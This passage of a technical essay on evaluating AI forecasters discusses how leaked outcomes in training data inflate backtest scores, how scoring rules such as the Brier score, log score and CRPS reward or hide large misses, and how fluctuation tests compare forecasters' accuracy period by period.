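The same degree of memory produces a gain over 300 times as large on the crisis question as on the calm one. On the calm question, the forecast made without memory of the answer was already nearly right, so there was little to gain.

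Including false alarms in the backtest doesn't solve this. Suppose a test covers 100 alarms, ten of which led to a crisis, and an honest forecaster gives every alarm a 10% chance. It scores 0.09 and can't tell the crises from the false alarms. With leakage of $w=0.3$, it gives 37% to the alarms that led to crises and 7% to the rest, and its score improves to 0.044. It then looks like a fairly good early-warning system, and 90% of the improvement comes from the ten crises.

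The formula covers only the Brier score, but other scores have the same problem. On the logarithmic score, the leak improves the result by 1.31 on the crisis question and 0.016 on the calm one. The formula also assumes that leaked information always helps, but a model that partly recalls a false report would do worse than one with no leaked information.

### Two ways to measure leakage

Since the backtest's own scores aren't enough, Zhang and Stadie bring in outside information in two ways.

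One method, which statisticians call regression discontinuity, looks for a sudden jump in the model's loss just after the training cutoff. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually with time, whereas memorised outcomes stop at the cutoff, so the size of the jump estimates the leakage there. The method needs an accurate cutoff date and similar questions on either side. It can underestimate leakage, because the web has had little time to report on events from the last weeks before the cutoff, and some later events, such as elections with decisive polls, were practically settled by then.

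A larger problem for crisis backtests is that the estimate applies only at the cutoff. A model with a December 2025 cutoff has probably absorbed much more about March 2020 than about November 2025, because people have been writing about 2020 for years. Extending the estimate to earlier dates requires an assumption about how performance without leaked answers changes over time. When Zhang and Stadie tried this on coding problems, the correction for one version of GPT-4o ranged from −0.105 to +0.172, depending on the curve they assumed.

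The other method compares the model with a clean one, whose training ended before any of the test outcomes. If $\Delta$ is the change in a model's loss from the earlier questions to the later ones, then

$$\text{Leakage} = \Delta_{\text{model}} - \Delta_{\text{clean}} .$$

Suppose the model's Brier score worsens from 0.10 to 0.18 and the clean model's from 0.15 to 0.19. The leakage is $0.08-0.04=0.04$, and the model's adjusted score on the earlier questions is 0.14. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

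The clean model can be worse overall, but its performance has to change at the same rate as the other model's would without leakage. An old, weak model has little recent knowledge that can go stale, so its scores barely change, and the leakage estimate then wrongly includes the stronger model's staleness. Zhang and Stadie illustrate this with a Qwen model. Its estimated leakage was 0.020 when compared with GPT-5, which they had chosen in advance as a good match, and 0.055 when compared with GPT-3.5-Turbo, though neither estimate was statistically significant.

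The method is hard to use on old crises. To measure leakage about 2020, an evaluator needs a comparison model trained on no text from 2020 or later. The year-by-year models from Kelly and colleagues meet that condition, but they are so much weaker than current systems that using them would probably overstate the leakage.

### A test with planted leaks

To check their methods, Zhang and Stadie created leakage of a known size. They trained two copies of a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters on the same 95 million tokens of ordinary text, mixed with machine-written news articles about 988 forecasting questions. The questions had all resolved before April 2026, an artificial cutoff. One copy's articles stated the real outcomes. The other copy got the same articles with the outcomes removed, so it gained recent background but not the answers. The number of articles about each question varied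 at random between 0 and 64.

On questions with no articles, the two copies did equally well. One article improved the informed copy's Brier score by about 0.01, sixteen improved it by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. The estimated $w$ rose from 0.24 with one article to 0.42 with 64. A past crisis has generated far more than 64 articles, though not all of them state an outcome so plainly.

The formula's predictions were fairly accurate. With 64 articles, the gain was 0.010 on the fifth of questions that the uninformed copy predicted best and 0.128 on the fifth it predicted worst. But the formula overestimated the gain on the worst-predicted fifth, where the model had absorbed only about 16% of the answer, compared with roughly half on easier questions. At $w=0.16$, the gain for the crisis in the table above would still be large, at 0.24 instead of 0.41.

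Sorting questions by how wrong a forecast turned out to be selects on the outcome. Zhang and Stadie also sorted them by how uncertain the crowd had been beforehand, and the pattern disappeared. With 64 articles, the gains were 0.068, 0.068 and 0.053 from the least to the most uncertain third, while the formula had predicted 0.127 for the most uncertain third. There is good reason to think that leakage exaggerates forecasting skill most for crises that surprised people, but the experiment doesn't show the same for periods that only looked risky in advance.

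The search for a jump at the cutoff also detected the leakage. The informed copy's scores jumped by 0.052 and the other's by 0.012, and there was no sign of leakage at a false cutoff 120 days earlier. However, the jump overstated the true leakage, which averaged 0.024 per question. This was partly because 83% of the planted outcomes were No, which made the informed copy lean towards No on every question. That did little harm before the cutoff, but 36% of the later questions resolved Yes, so its later scores got worse and the jump grew. A jump is therefore good evidence that later text has affected a model, but its size doesn't reliably show how much to subtract from the model's score.

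### GPT-5.5 and the models that passed

Zhang and Stadie found one clear sign of leakage when they tested current models with forecasting questions, and it was in GPT-5.5, which has a stated cutoff of December 2025. They compared its backtested forecasts with forecasts that two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1, had submitted to ForecastBench. The earlier models' forecasts could not contain leaked outcomes because they were submitted live. GPT-5.5's performance relative to those forecasts dropped by 0.078 at its cutoff, with a 95% interval from 0.057 to 0.124.

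This is fairly strong evidence that leakage occurred, but its size is uncertain. Only 60 of the questions resolved before the cutoff. The same method also found a statistically significant jump of 0.030 at a false cutoff in April 2026, where there should have been none. When Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5 with models from other companies, the jump was 0.034 and not significant. Those models had January 2026 cutoffs, so they may have memorised the same outcomes, which would hide some of GPT-5.5's leakage. A backtest of GPT-5.5 on events from late 2025 is therefore likely to overstate its forecasting skill. This doesn't imply that OpenAI cheated, since a general-purpose model is supposed to learn about world events.

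Three other models (DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.4) showed no significant jump at their own cutoffs. In the comparisons with GPT-5 as the clean model, none of five models showed significant leakage. These results don't show that the models are clean. A test of this kind has an 80% chance of detecting leakage only if the leakage is at least about 2.8 times the standard error of the estimate. The smallest reliably detectable effect was therefore between 0.046 and 0.111, depending on the model.

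Those limits are large compared with the differences that benchmarks are meant to measure. By Dominus's figures, superforecasters lead the market on ForecastBench by less than 0.02. The most sensitive cutoff test could reliably detect only jumps of 0.053 or more, about the size of the jump that the planted leaks caused. Detecting leakage as small as the superforecasters' lead would take roughly nine times as many independent questions.

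The result for the Qwen model is weaker still. Its developer gives its cutoff only as 2026, so Zhang and Stadie tested for a change in July 2025, which probably falls within its training period. If the model had memorised outcomes from before and after that date equally well, the test would have missed the leakage.

### Keeping the answers out

Because these estimates are so imprecise, it's better to prevent leaks where possible. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) does this by giving a model only questions that resolved after its training cutoff and cutting off searches at the day before the answer became known. A second language model then removes any search result that contains later information. This second model never sees the question, so it can't favour results that point to the right answer.

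They ran four models on 300 questions with different levels of protection. The scores below are out of 100 and give more weight to harder types of question.

| Model | No search | Date limit and content filter | Date limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 45 | 56 | 72 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41 | 58 | 73 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 42 | 61 | 73 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 41 | 59 | 72 |

Removing the content filter raised scores by 13 to 16 points. In the main benchmark, the best and worst of 27 model set-ups were 11 points apart, so the choice of filter could matter more than the choice of model. Ma and colleagues audited 10,000 results that had passed the filter and found later facts in 137 (1.37%).

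Not all of those 13 to 16 points came from leaks. The filter discarded nearly 60% of search results, including some harmless ones such as schedules of future events and speculation. That could matter a great deal in a crisis backtest, because a good forecaster should have found articles from January 2020 that speculated about a pandemic. Filtering can also make a forecaster look too good. Paleka and colleagues point out that the filter may drop a misleading article that was later corrected, so the forecaster avoids a mistake it would have made at the time.

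Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, present TimeSPEC, a system that checks the model's reasons one claim at a time. It searches with a date limit and drafts a forecast. A supervising step then splits the draft's reasoning into claims and looks up when each one first became public. The system discards claims that are too recent, searches for replacements, and bases its final forecast on the claims that passed.

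They also measure how much the leaked claims mattered. The influence $\phi_i$ of a claim is the average change in the prediction when they add it to different combinations of the other claims, a quantity known as its Shapley value. If $\ell_i$ is 1 for a leaked claim and 0 otherwise, then

$$\text{Leakage rate} = \frac{\sum_i |\phi_i|\,\ell_i}{\sum_i |\phi_i|} .$$

For three claims with influences of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, of which only the first leaked, the rate is 50%.

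On 1,942 questions from before the models' cutoffs, ordinary date-limited search had leakage rates of 13.1% for Qwen3.5, 8.9% for Kimi-K2.5 and 4.7% for Claude Sonnet 4. TimeSPEC cut these to between 0.8% and 1.8%, while Brier scores worsened by at most 0.015. On another 827 questions from after the cutoffs, whose answers the models could not have memorised, date-limited search still had leakage rates of 17 to 19%, compared with less than 1% without search. This is good independent support for the finding that search engines' date limits don't work.

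TimeSPEC's weakness is that it checks only what the model writes down. Li and colleagues found reasoning that looked free of leaked information alongside forecasts that seemed to benefit from memory, and TimeSPEC doesn't remove any memory from the model that writes its final forecast. The small loss of accuracy might mean that there was little leakage to remove, or that memory was still helping.

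Evaluators could also store dated copies of web pages, which El Lahib and colleagues recommend but did not test. The copies would not include later edits, but if a current search engine ranks them, it may still put the virology institute near the top.

Another option, tried by researchers in finance, is to disguise the episode by removing names and dates. This is more promising for an obscure company than for a famous crisis. For example, a rise in US unemployment from about 4% to nearly 15% in a single month identifies April 2020 even without a date.

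None of these methods removes the memory of 2008 or 2020 from a current model. OracleProto avoids the problem by excluding questions about such past events, and its earliest question resolved in March 2026. The small models trained only on text up to a given date also avoid it, provided their developers dated the text correctly. An evaluator could give one of these models and a current model the same stored documents from the time. If the current model does better, its lead will reflect both greater ability and any leakage, so the lead is a rough upper limit on how far leakage could have raised its score above the small model's. To test the strongest models without risking leaked outcomes, an evaluator has to wait for live results or simulate a world whose history isn't in any training text.

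## Choosing a score that registers large misses

Even a test without leaked answers can favour the wrong forecaster if its score gives little credit for foreseeing rare events, as the average Brier score does. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with 50 questions about coin flips and 50 about rare events with a 5% chance each.

| Forecaster | Brier score, coin flips | Brier score, rare events | Average |
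|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the base rates | 0.25 | 0.0475 | 0.149 |
| Foresees every rare event | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Forecasts the coin flips somewhat better | 0.15 | 0.0475 | 0.099 |

The last forecaster cannot tell which rare events will happen, yet it comfortably beats one that foresees them all. Perfect foresight gains at most 0.0475 per rare question on average, because always answering 5% loses only that much.

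The Brier score also penalises forecasters only lightly for dismissing a risk. Stating 0.1% for an event with a 5% chance adds 0.0024 to the average penalty, about the same as giving a fair coin a 55% chance of heads. The logarithmic score penalises misplaced near-certainty without limit. Under that score, dismissing the risk adds 0.148 and misjudging the coin adds 0.005, so the dismissed risk counts about 30 times as much.

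The log score also nearly closes the gap between the two better forecasters in the table. If the one that is good at coin flips is calibrated and always answers about 18% or 82%, it averages 0.338, compared with 0.347 for the one that foresees every rare event.

An evaluator who prefers the Brier score can report separate averages for low-risk and uncertain questions, sorted beforehand by the crowd's probability. Accuracy, the share of questions on which a forecaster was on the right side of 50%, is no substitute, because a forecaster can get about 95% on the rare events by always answering No.

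### Wrong resolutions distort the log score

The log score penalizes confident misses severely, which is a drawback when the evaluator records some outcomes wrongly. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, an AI search tool resolved 1 to 5% of questions incorrectly. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket has also made mistaken or disputed resolutions.

If a share $\eta$ of answers is wrong in either direction, an event with probability $q$ has a recorded answer of Yes with probability

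$$r = \eta + (1-2\eta)q .$$

If 3% of recorded answers are wrong, an event with a 0.1% chance is recorded as Yes 3.1% of the time. A forecaster that states the true chance, 0.1%, gets a log score of 6.9 each time this happens. On average, its log score is 0.077 worse than if it had stated 3.1%, but its Brier score is only 0.0009 worse.

Paleka and colleagues work out how much caution this rewards. They assume that the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that a forecaster reports them honestly except that it never goes below $t$ or above $1-t$. Its expected log score is

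$$\tfrac12+\eta-t(1+2\eta)-\log(1-t) ,$$

which is lowest at $t=2\eta/(1+2\eta)$. With 5% of answers wrong, the best limit is about 9%, so the score would favour a forecaster that gives even a virtually impossible event a 9% chance.

It's therefore worth having two people resolve every question independently. Rechecking only the questions a forecaster did badly on would bias the results, because errors in its favor would remain. The evaluator can also set limits in advance, such as treating probabilities below 1% as 1% and those above 99% as 99%. The worst possible log score is then 4.6. The score remains proper, but forecasts of 1% and 0.01% now receive the same score.

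### When more capable models get worse scores

In May 2026, Merrill and colleagues found that the Brier score and the CRPS disagreed, and traced the disagreement to quantities that grow quickly and may then reverse. More capable language models gave long-range forecasts of these quantities that looked better by the Brier score but were worse by the CRPS.

Much of the evidence comes from FBSim, a benchmark that Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) describe in *ForecastBench-Sim*. It uses Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations build cities, trade and fight. The team ran 11 games between computer players and paused each at turn 60. A forecaster reads a report of about 300 lines on the game so far, then predicts quantities such as a civilisation's treasury 30 to 210 turns later. For each quantity it gives five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th. Because the games are new,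 no training text contains their outcomes. The models answered questions about the current state of the game almost perfectly, so misreading the reports doesn't explain their forecasting failures.

Merrill and colleagues ranked models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard benchmarks, and compared that ranking with the models' forecasting scores. A rank correlation of +1 means that more capable models always did better, and −1 means they always did worse. The correlation across 28 models was +0.67 at 30 turns but −0.42 at 210 turns when forecasts were scored with the CRPS, which grows with the distance between forecast and outcome. It was +0.45 when yes-or-no questions about the same games were scored with the Brier score.

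The two types of question might have tested different skills, so the team also converted the percentile forecasts into probabilities that each quantity would exceed its median outcome. On the four quantities that often fell during the games (treasury, territory, population and number of cities), the correlation was +0.50 using the Brier score and −0.51 using the CRPS. Since the forecasts were identical, the choice of score must have caused the reversal.

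### Simulated epidemics and real data

To find out what triggers the effect, the team simulated 50 epidemics with the standard SIR model, which divides a population of $N$ people into susceptible ($S$), infected ($I$) and recovered. The daily change in the number infected is

$$\Delta I = \beta\,\frac{S I}{N} - \gamma I ,$$

where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $\gamma$ the recovery rate. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow by the same percentage each day. On a random day between 70 and 149, a public-health intervention permanently cuts $\beta$ by 30 to 70%. The models saw only the first 60 days, as a list of numbers without any explanation.

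For comparison, the team used series that grew in a straight line and then dropped. They also tested several kinds of real data, again without labels.

| Data | How far ahead | Rank correlation by CRPS | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | Up to 210 days | −0.62 | −0.83 to −0.26 |
| Straight-line growth, then a drop | Up to 210 steps | +0.61 | +0.30 to +0.82 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | 30 to 210 days | −0.54 | −0.78 to −0.19 |
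| House prices in 19 US metropolitan areas, from December 2005 | 36 months | −0.67 | −0.82 to −0.40 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 | −0.82 to −0.25 |
| Measles cases in US states, 1928–1962 | 16 weeks | −0.42 | −0.70 to −0.03 |

More capable models also did better on straight-line growth when the drop was permanent (+0.70), so a break alone doesn't produce the effect. Merrill and colleagues conclude that the effect requires both accelerating growth and a reversal.

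The tests left out cases where accelerating growth continues, on the grounds that they wouldn't help to identify the cause. But these cases would help anyone choosing a forecaster. A model that extrapolates the acceleration should do well when growth continues, so its overall value depends on how often growth reverses.

Only some of these reversals are structural breaks. The simulated intervention is a structural break because it permanently changes how the disease spreads. A measles season normally ends because the virus runs out of susceptible children, without any change in the underlying process. The finding is therefore about forecasting growth that ends, whether or not a structural break ends it.

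### How one percentile can dominate the score

The effect comes mainly from the 90th percentile. For the four FBSim quantities that often fell, the correlation between capability and performance on that percentile went from +0.78 at 30 turns to −0.57 at 210 turns, while the correlation for the 10th percentile barely changed. More capable models raised their upper percentiles to follow the growth but didn't reduce their lower ones to match.

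Suppose an outbreak has reached 100 cases a week, with a 30% chance of growing to 900 and a 70% chance of falling to 50. The table shows the pinball loss, which scores a single percentile, for three possible forecasts of the 90th percentile.

| Forecast | Stated 90th percentile | Loss if cases fall to 50 | Loss if cases reach 900 | Average loss | Average loss on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
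| Cautious | 200 | 15 | 630 | 200 | 0.50 |
| Bold | 1,000 | 95 | 10 | 70 | 0.21 |
| Runaway | 50,000 | 4,995 | 4,910 | 4,970 | 0.60 |

The bold forecast does best because the true 90th percentile is 900. At this percentile, the loss for overshooting is only a tenth of the distance, so a forecast has to overshoot enormously before it scores worse than the cautious one. Exponential extrapolation can easily overshoot that much, since something that doubles every week grows about a billionfold in 210 days.

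If the runaway forecaster gives a 40% chance that cases will exceed 500 and the cautious one gives 2%, their expected Brier scores on that yes-or-no question are 0.22 and 0.29, so the runaway forecaster wins. It might also give a 12% chance that cases will exceed 40,000, and it would lose only 0.014 if they didn't. But the CRPS adds up such losses over every threshold, including tens of thousands above the outcome.

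Something like this seems to have happened with measles. Merrill and colleagues computed Brier scores at nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes, and more capable models did better at every one. The CRPS penalty therefore probably came from thresholds higher than almost any real outbreak. Merrill and colleagues suggest using Brier scores at several high thresholds instead of the CRPS, but the thresholds would have to be far above anything in the data to catch this failure.

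### Runaway forecasts or too much optimism about growth?

A result in the paper's appendix complicates its headline finding. On average across models, only 61% of outcomes fell below the stated 90th percentile in FBSim at 210 turns, and only 21% did for measles at 16 weeks, so most measles outbreaks were larger than the models' 90th percentiles. More capable models came closer to the correct 90% in both tests, with correlations of +0.53 and +0.54.

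The more capable models' upper percentiles were therefore better calibrated but had worse CRPS scores. Merrill and colleagues attribute this to routine seasons, when these models' high percentiles sit far above the outcome. That can't be usual for measles, because outcomes fell below the 90th percentile only about a fifth of the time. A few huge overshoots are a more likely explanation. At 16 weeks, three Mistral models had average scores of roughly 390 to 420 cases, while o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and a version of Grok 4.1 averaged above 100,000. Without the Mistral models, the correlation weakens to −0.20 and is no longer significant.

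An occasional absurd forecast is still a serious fault, but it needs a different remedy from a tendency to overestimate growth. A user could catch a forecast of a billion cases with a simple plausibility check, whereas lowering every upper percentile would make the forecasts for most measles seasons worse.

Another failure in FBSim may matter more to someone worried about collapse. Lee and colleagues report that at the two longest horizons, about half of treasury outcomes fell below the 10th percentile, when only one in ten should have. In Merrill and colleagues' wider check of the four quantities, the share of outcomes below the 10th percentile was unrelated to capability (+0.01), so more capable models were no better at allowing for a crash.

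### The Llama comparison

A correlation across companies can't show whether capability itself causes the problem, because models differ in many other ways. Merrill and colleagues therefore compared four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, a base model and an "instruct" model at both 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. The base models were trained only to continue text, while Meta trained the instruct models further to follow instructions. The models continued 100 new simulated epidemics as plain lists of numbers, ten times each.

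| Model | Median CRPS at 210 days | Trimmed mean, without the most extreme scores |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, base | 190 | 3,100 |
| 70 billion, instruct | 230 | 1.1 million |
| 405 billion, base | 680 | 67,000 |
| 405 billion, instruct | 23,000 | $3.6\times10^{16}$ |

Larger size and further training both made the scores worse. Further training raised the CRPS at least tenfold in 41% of epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. It never raised the CRPS that much on straight-line growth at this horizon. The ordinary mean for the largest instruct model was about $4\times10^{54}$, which is not useful for judging a typical forecast.

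This comparison is better evidence of a cause than the correlations, because the four models share a design. But it covers only one older family of models, "further training" combines instruction-following, safety training and formatting, and the team didn't ask for forecasts using the five percentiles from the rest of the paper. The different method does show that the runaway forecasts don't depend on how the team turned percentiles into a distribution.

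### Naming the subject helps unevenly

An unlabeled list of rising numbers is an odd forecasting task, and a model might forecast more cautiously if told that the numbers are COVID-19 cases. Telling models the country and start date changed the COVID-19 correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. It also removed most of the effect for house prices, but none of it for hyperinflation.

The COVID-19 result may be partly due to leaked answers, since more capable models probably remember more of how the epidemic went. The measles test avoids this problem because the team told models only that the series followed "a communicable disease in a population". The correlation moved from −0.50 to −0.08 at 20 weeks and from −0.45 to −0.27 at 16 weeks. This is reasonable evidence that knowing the subject helps, though the remaining effect is hard to measure with only 23 models.

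When the team asked four models what was happening in each country at the time, 46 of 48 answers correctly identified the crisis, so missing background knowledge doesn't explain the hyperinflation result. In a forecast for Brazil in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise prices but still continued the trend. Its central forecast was about seven million times too high. A generic warning that the trend "may or may not continue" weakened the effect for house prices but didn't help with COVID-19 or hyperinflation.

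### What influenza adds

Merrill and colleagues specified the trigger before looking at measles or influenza, and expected no effect in diseases that lacked it. For influenza, they found no significant correlation on either 50 modern series (+0.14) or the worst epidemic years between 1919 and 1951 (+0.22), though the historical test included only seven models.

The proposed explanation for influenza's lack of effect is that it doesn't rise steeply enough. Even in the most explosive historical epidemics, the median overshoot was a factor of three. This is plausible, but influenza does grow quickly and then reverse, so on a literal reading of the trigger it should have shown some effect. The result rules out the idea that any disease data will produce the effect, but it leaves open how fast growth has to be. Someone testing a forecaster therefore can't yet tell in advance which series will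 produce it.

### How well the finding holds up

Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because growth in each had reversed. Selecting on the outcome in this way penalises any forecaster that assigned continued growth an appropriate probability. They acknowledge that these three tests can't show how often models would fail in practice. FBSim and measles are fairer tests because the team included all the games and every measles season with enough data, though every measles season eventually peaks.

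The confidence intervals also omit an important source of uncertainty, because they show how the correlations might change with different models but not with different games. All of FBSim's roughly 330 numerical questions at each horizon come from the same 11 games, and treasuries fell by more than 40% from their peak in 91% of cases. Leaving out the treasury questions weakened the correlation at 210 turns to −0.26, which isn't significant. The result is more robust to the choice of models. The correlation was stronger among OpenAI's ten models alone (−0.80), and the result held when the team kept only one model from each release family.

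In the tests outside FBSim, the team set most models that can reason at length to their minimum effort. The evidence suggests that this didn't cause careless extrapolation. In FBSim, where models used their default settings, the correlation was −0.56 among the 11 models that reasoned at length, though with so few models this wasn't quite significant. The team also reran three leading models on 300 measles series with more reasoning, and the models' long-range scores hardly changed.

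Other evidence on reasoning is mixed. Xu and colleagues describe a study of prediction-market questions in which reasoning models were more overconfident. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions drawn from the news. More reasoning raised the share of outcomes that fell inside Claude Opus 4.5's intervals from 65% to 73%, but had little consistent effect on the share for GPT-5.1.

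The study by Merrill and colleagues tested no model more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, so it can't show whether current models have the same fault. No direct reply seems to have appeared, but QuantSightBench, a later study, offers some hints. Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google produced better intervals than their predecessors, although even the intervals from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 11 models, contained only 79% of outcomes. But few of the questions in QuantSightBench resemble an epidemic that suddenly changes course.

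*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a replication. It used the same game with modified rules, 475 worlds instead of 11, and newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, all with reasoning on. Forecast horizons ran from 60 to 300 turns. More capable models gave better numerical forecasts, with rank correlations of +0.84 in the main test, +0.92 in worlds with altered settings, and +0.67 when models saw the world from only one civilisation's position.

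The scoring in CivWorldBench would largely hide the problem, so its results don't establish that newer models have fixed it. Li and colleagues measured treasury and population on a logarithmic scale. They also compared each model's loss with that of a simple trend forecast and capped the result, so that within one world a group of forecasts could never count as more than twice as bad as the trend. A forecast a million times too high would therefore score little worse than one that was moderately wrong. The models, the capability index and the information in the prompts also differed. Rescoring the same forecasts with the ordinary CRPS would show how much of the improvement is real.

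### Which scores to report together

There are good reasons to use a logarithmic scale. QuantSightBench includes both percentages and quantities above 100,000, and on the original scale the largest quantities would decide the average. Its score for a 90% interval from $l$ to $u$ is

$$(\log u-\log l)+20\times d ,$$

where $d$ is the distance, also in logarithms, by which the outcome $y$ falls outside the interval. It's still a proper score, since the same transformation applies to forecasts and outcomes. However, it treats a jump from 10 to 100 hospital patients as equal to one from 1,000 to 10,000, and a hospital manager wouldn't. In the outbreak example above, the runaway forecast is about 25 times as bad as the cautious one on the original scale and only 20% worse on the log scale.

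Combining scores with a geometric mean also mutes large misses. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) combines CRPS values across variables this way. With 100 variables, making one score a million times worse would raise the geometric mean by only about 15%.

The ordinary CRPS can also hide changes in the tails, because it averages over the whole distribution. *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models for Adaptive Probabilistic Electricity Load* (2026) reports one test in which a correction to electricity forecasts improved the CRPS by 1.2% but the loss at the 1st percentile by 14%. A grid operator preparing for unusual demand would care much more about the second figure.

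For yes-or-no questions, Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the logarithmic score and calibration. For tests that include possible breaks, it makes sense to add several measures for numerical forecasts.

| Measure | What it registers | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, with low-risk questions separate | Skill at each level of risk, with little distortion from wrong resolutions | Whether a forecaster said 1% or 0.01% before a miss |
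| Log score, with a floor set in advance | Near-certainty that proved wrong | Differences below the floor |
| CRPS in original units | The size of errors in cases, dollars or degrees | Good typical performance, if a few forecasts run away |
| CRPS on a log scale | Typical performance across quantities of different sizes | The full cost of runaway forecasts |
| Share of outcomes beyond the 10th and 90th percentiles, with the pinball loss for each | Which tail is wrong | Anything beyond those percentiles |

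Judging forecasts by calibration alone can make the more useful one look worse. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster that gives each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to five favourites, including the winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. It looks badly calibrated because one in five of its 10% forecasts came true, but it is more useful and has a better Brier score (0.0085 compared with 0.0099).

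If harm begins at a known level, such as a hospital's capacity, the threshold-weighted CRPS is a useful addition. The range it scores should have no upper limit, because with a cap the score would ignore how far a runaway forecast went above it. To score the extreme tail, the evaluator also has to ask for percentiles below the 10th and above the 90th.

The evaluator should choose the main score before seeing any results, based on which errors would do the most harm, and publish the individual forecasts along with the average scores. If one forecaster has the better CRPS in original units and another has the better CRPS on a log scale, a handful of forecasts may explain the difference. Readers should be able to see whether those forecasts were sensible warnings or impossible numbers.

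## Comparing accuracy period by period

Even with a well-chosen score, an average over the whole test doesn't show whether a forecaster led throughout or, like forecaster B in the earlier example, only in break weeks. Econometricians have several tests for this, all of which start from the difference between two forecasters' losses on each date (a loss is any score on which lower is better).

### The Diebold-Mariano test

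The economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed the standard test of equal accuracy in 1995. Suppose forecasters C and D both make forecasts on $T$ dates. For each date $t$, the evaluator subtracts D's loss from C's:

$$d_t = L_{C,t} - L_{D,t} .$$

Positive differences favour D. The test statistic is

$$DM = \frac{\sqrt{T}\,\bar d}{\hat\sigma} ,$$

where $\bar d$ is the average difference and $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the differences, with an allowance for correlation between neighbouring dates. In a long test of two equally accurate forecasters, the statistic falls outside ±1.96 only 5% of the time. Short tests need adjusted critical values, which *ForeComp* (2026), a package for the programming language R, provides. If a benchmark has many questions a week, it makes sense to average the differences within each week first, because the same news can affect all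 of them.

The test uses only the average difference in accuracy, so opposite advantages can cancel out. *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy* (Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which one forecaster leads for half the test period and the other leads by the same amount for the rest. The average difference is then zero, and the test can't detect that the forecasters differed.

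### The fluctuation test, step by step

In *Forecast Comparisons in Unstable Environments* (2008), Giacomini and Rossi proposed the fluctuation test, which repeats the accuracy comparison in a window that moves through the test period. The invented series below covers 20 weeks, with a break at the start of week 9 and a return to normal after week 14.

| Weeks | C's Brier score minus D's, in hundredths | Sum |
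|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | −3, −1, −4, −2, −3, −1, −2, −4 | −20 |
| 9–14 | 5, 7, 4, 8, 6, 6 | 36 |
| 15–20 | −2, −3, −1, −4, −2, −3 | −15 |

The differences add up to 1, so their average is 0.05. Their standard deviation is 4.06, which gives a Diebold-Mariano statistic of 0.06 if we ignore any correlation between weeks for now. By that test, C and D are almost evenly matched.

For the fluctuation test, the evaluator first chooses a window length $m$, before looking at the results. Here it is six weeks, or 30% of the test. The evaluator then adds up the differences in weeks 1–6, weeks 2–7 and so on, and scales each sum:

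$$F = \frac{1}{\hat\sigma\sqrt{m}}\sum_{\text{window}} d_t .$$

In this example that means dividing by $4.06\times\sqrt{6}$, or about 9.93. Six of the 15 windows are shown below.

| Window | Sum of differences | $F$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–6 | −14 | −1.41 |
| Weeks 3–8 | −16 | −1.61 |
| Weeks 7–12 | 18 | 1.81 |
| Weeks 9–14 | 36 | 3.62 |
| Weeks 11–16 | 19 | 1.91 |
| Weeks 15–20 | −15 | −1.51 |

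Finally, the evaluator takes the largest value of $F$, ignoring its sign, and compares it with a special critical value. For a window of 30% this is 3.01. It has to be higher than 1.96 because the largest of many values will often be high by luck. Here the largest is 3.62, so the test rejects equal accuracy. (Twenty weeks is too short for a real application, since the critical values assume a long test.)

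*Fluctuation test*, Krueger's manual page for an R version of the test, explains that the null hypothesis is that both methods perform equally well at all times, and the alternative is that they differ at least once. The example therefore gives evidence that D was better around weeks 9–14, but C's lead in the calm weeks never gets beyond −1.61 and could be luck.

Rossi recommends the one-time reversal test when one forecaster may have permanently overtaken the other, as might happen after a lasting break. For each possible switching date, leaving out the first and last 15% of the test period, the evaluator calculates a statistic to check whether the average difference in accuracy is zero both before and after that date. The largest statistic determines the result and gives an estimate of when the switch happened. *Implementing tests for forecast evaluation in the presence of instabilities*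 (Rossi and Soupre, 2017) provides a version of the fluctuation test for the statistics program Stata.

Rossi's survey applies the fluctuation test to two forecasts of the pound-dollar exchange rate. One assumes no change, and the other uses the gap between British and American interest rates. Over the whole period since 1973, their mean squared errors were almost equal (0.0245 for no change and 0.0249 for the interest-rate model). The test suggests that the interest-rate model was better in the mid-1980s but not afterwards.

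### How an advantage can escape the test

Both that result and the test are disputed. Martins and Perron (2016), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, object to how Giacomini and Rossi calculated $\hat\sigma$. In their simulations and applications, Giacomini and Rossi assumed that loss differences on neighbouring dates were uncorrelated. But when one forecaster overtakes the other in accuracy, the differences come in runs of the same sign and therefore look correlated. Allowing for this correlation raises $\hat\sigma$ and lowers every value of $F$, which makes the change in accuracy harder to detect.

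In the invented series, even a light allowance for correlation between weeks, which gives half weight to adjacent weeks and none to longer lags, raises $\hat\sigma$ from 4.06 to 5.18. The largest $F$ then falls from 3.62 to 2.84, below the critical value of 3.01, so the test no longer rejects equal accuracy. If every phase lasted twice as long with the same gaps and noise, the largest $F$ would exceed 3.01 again.

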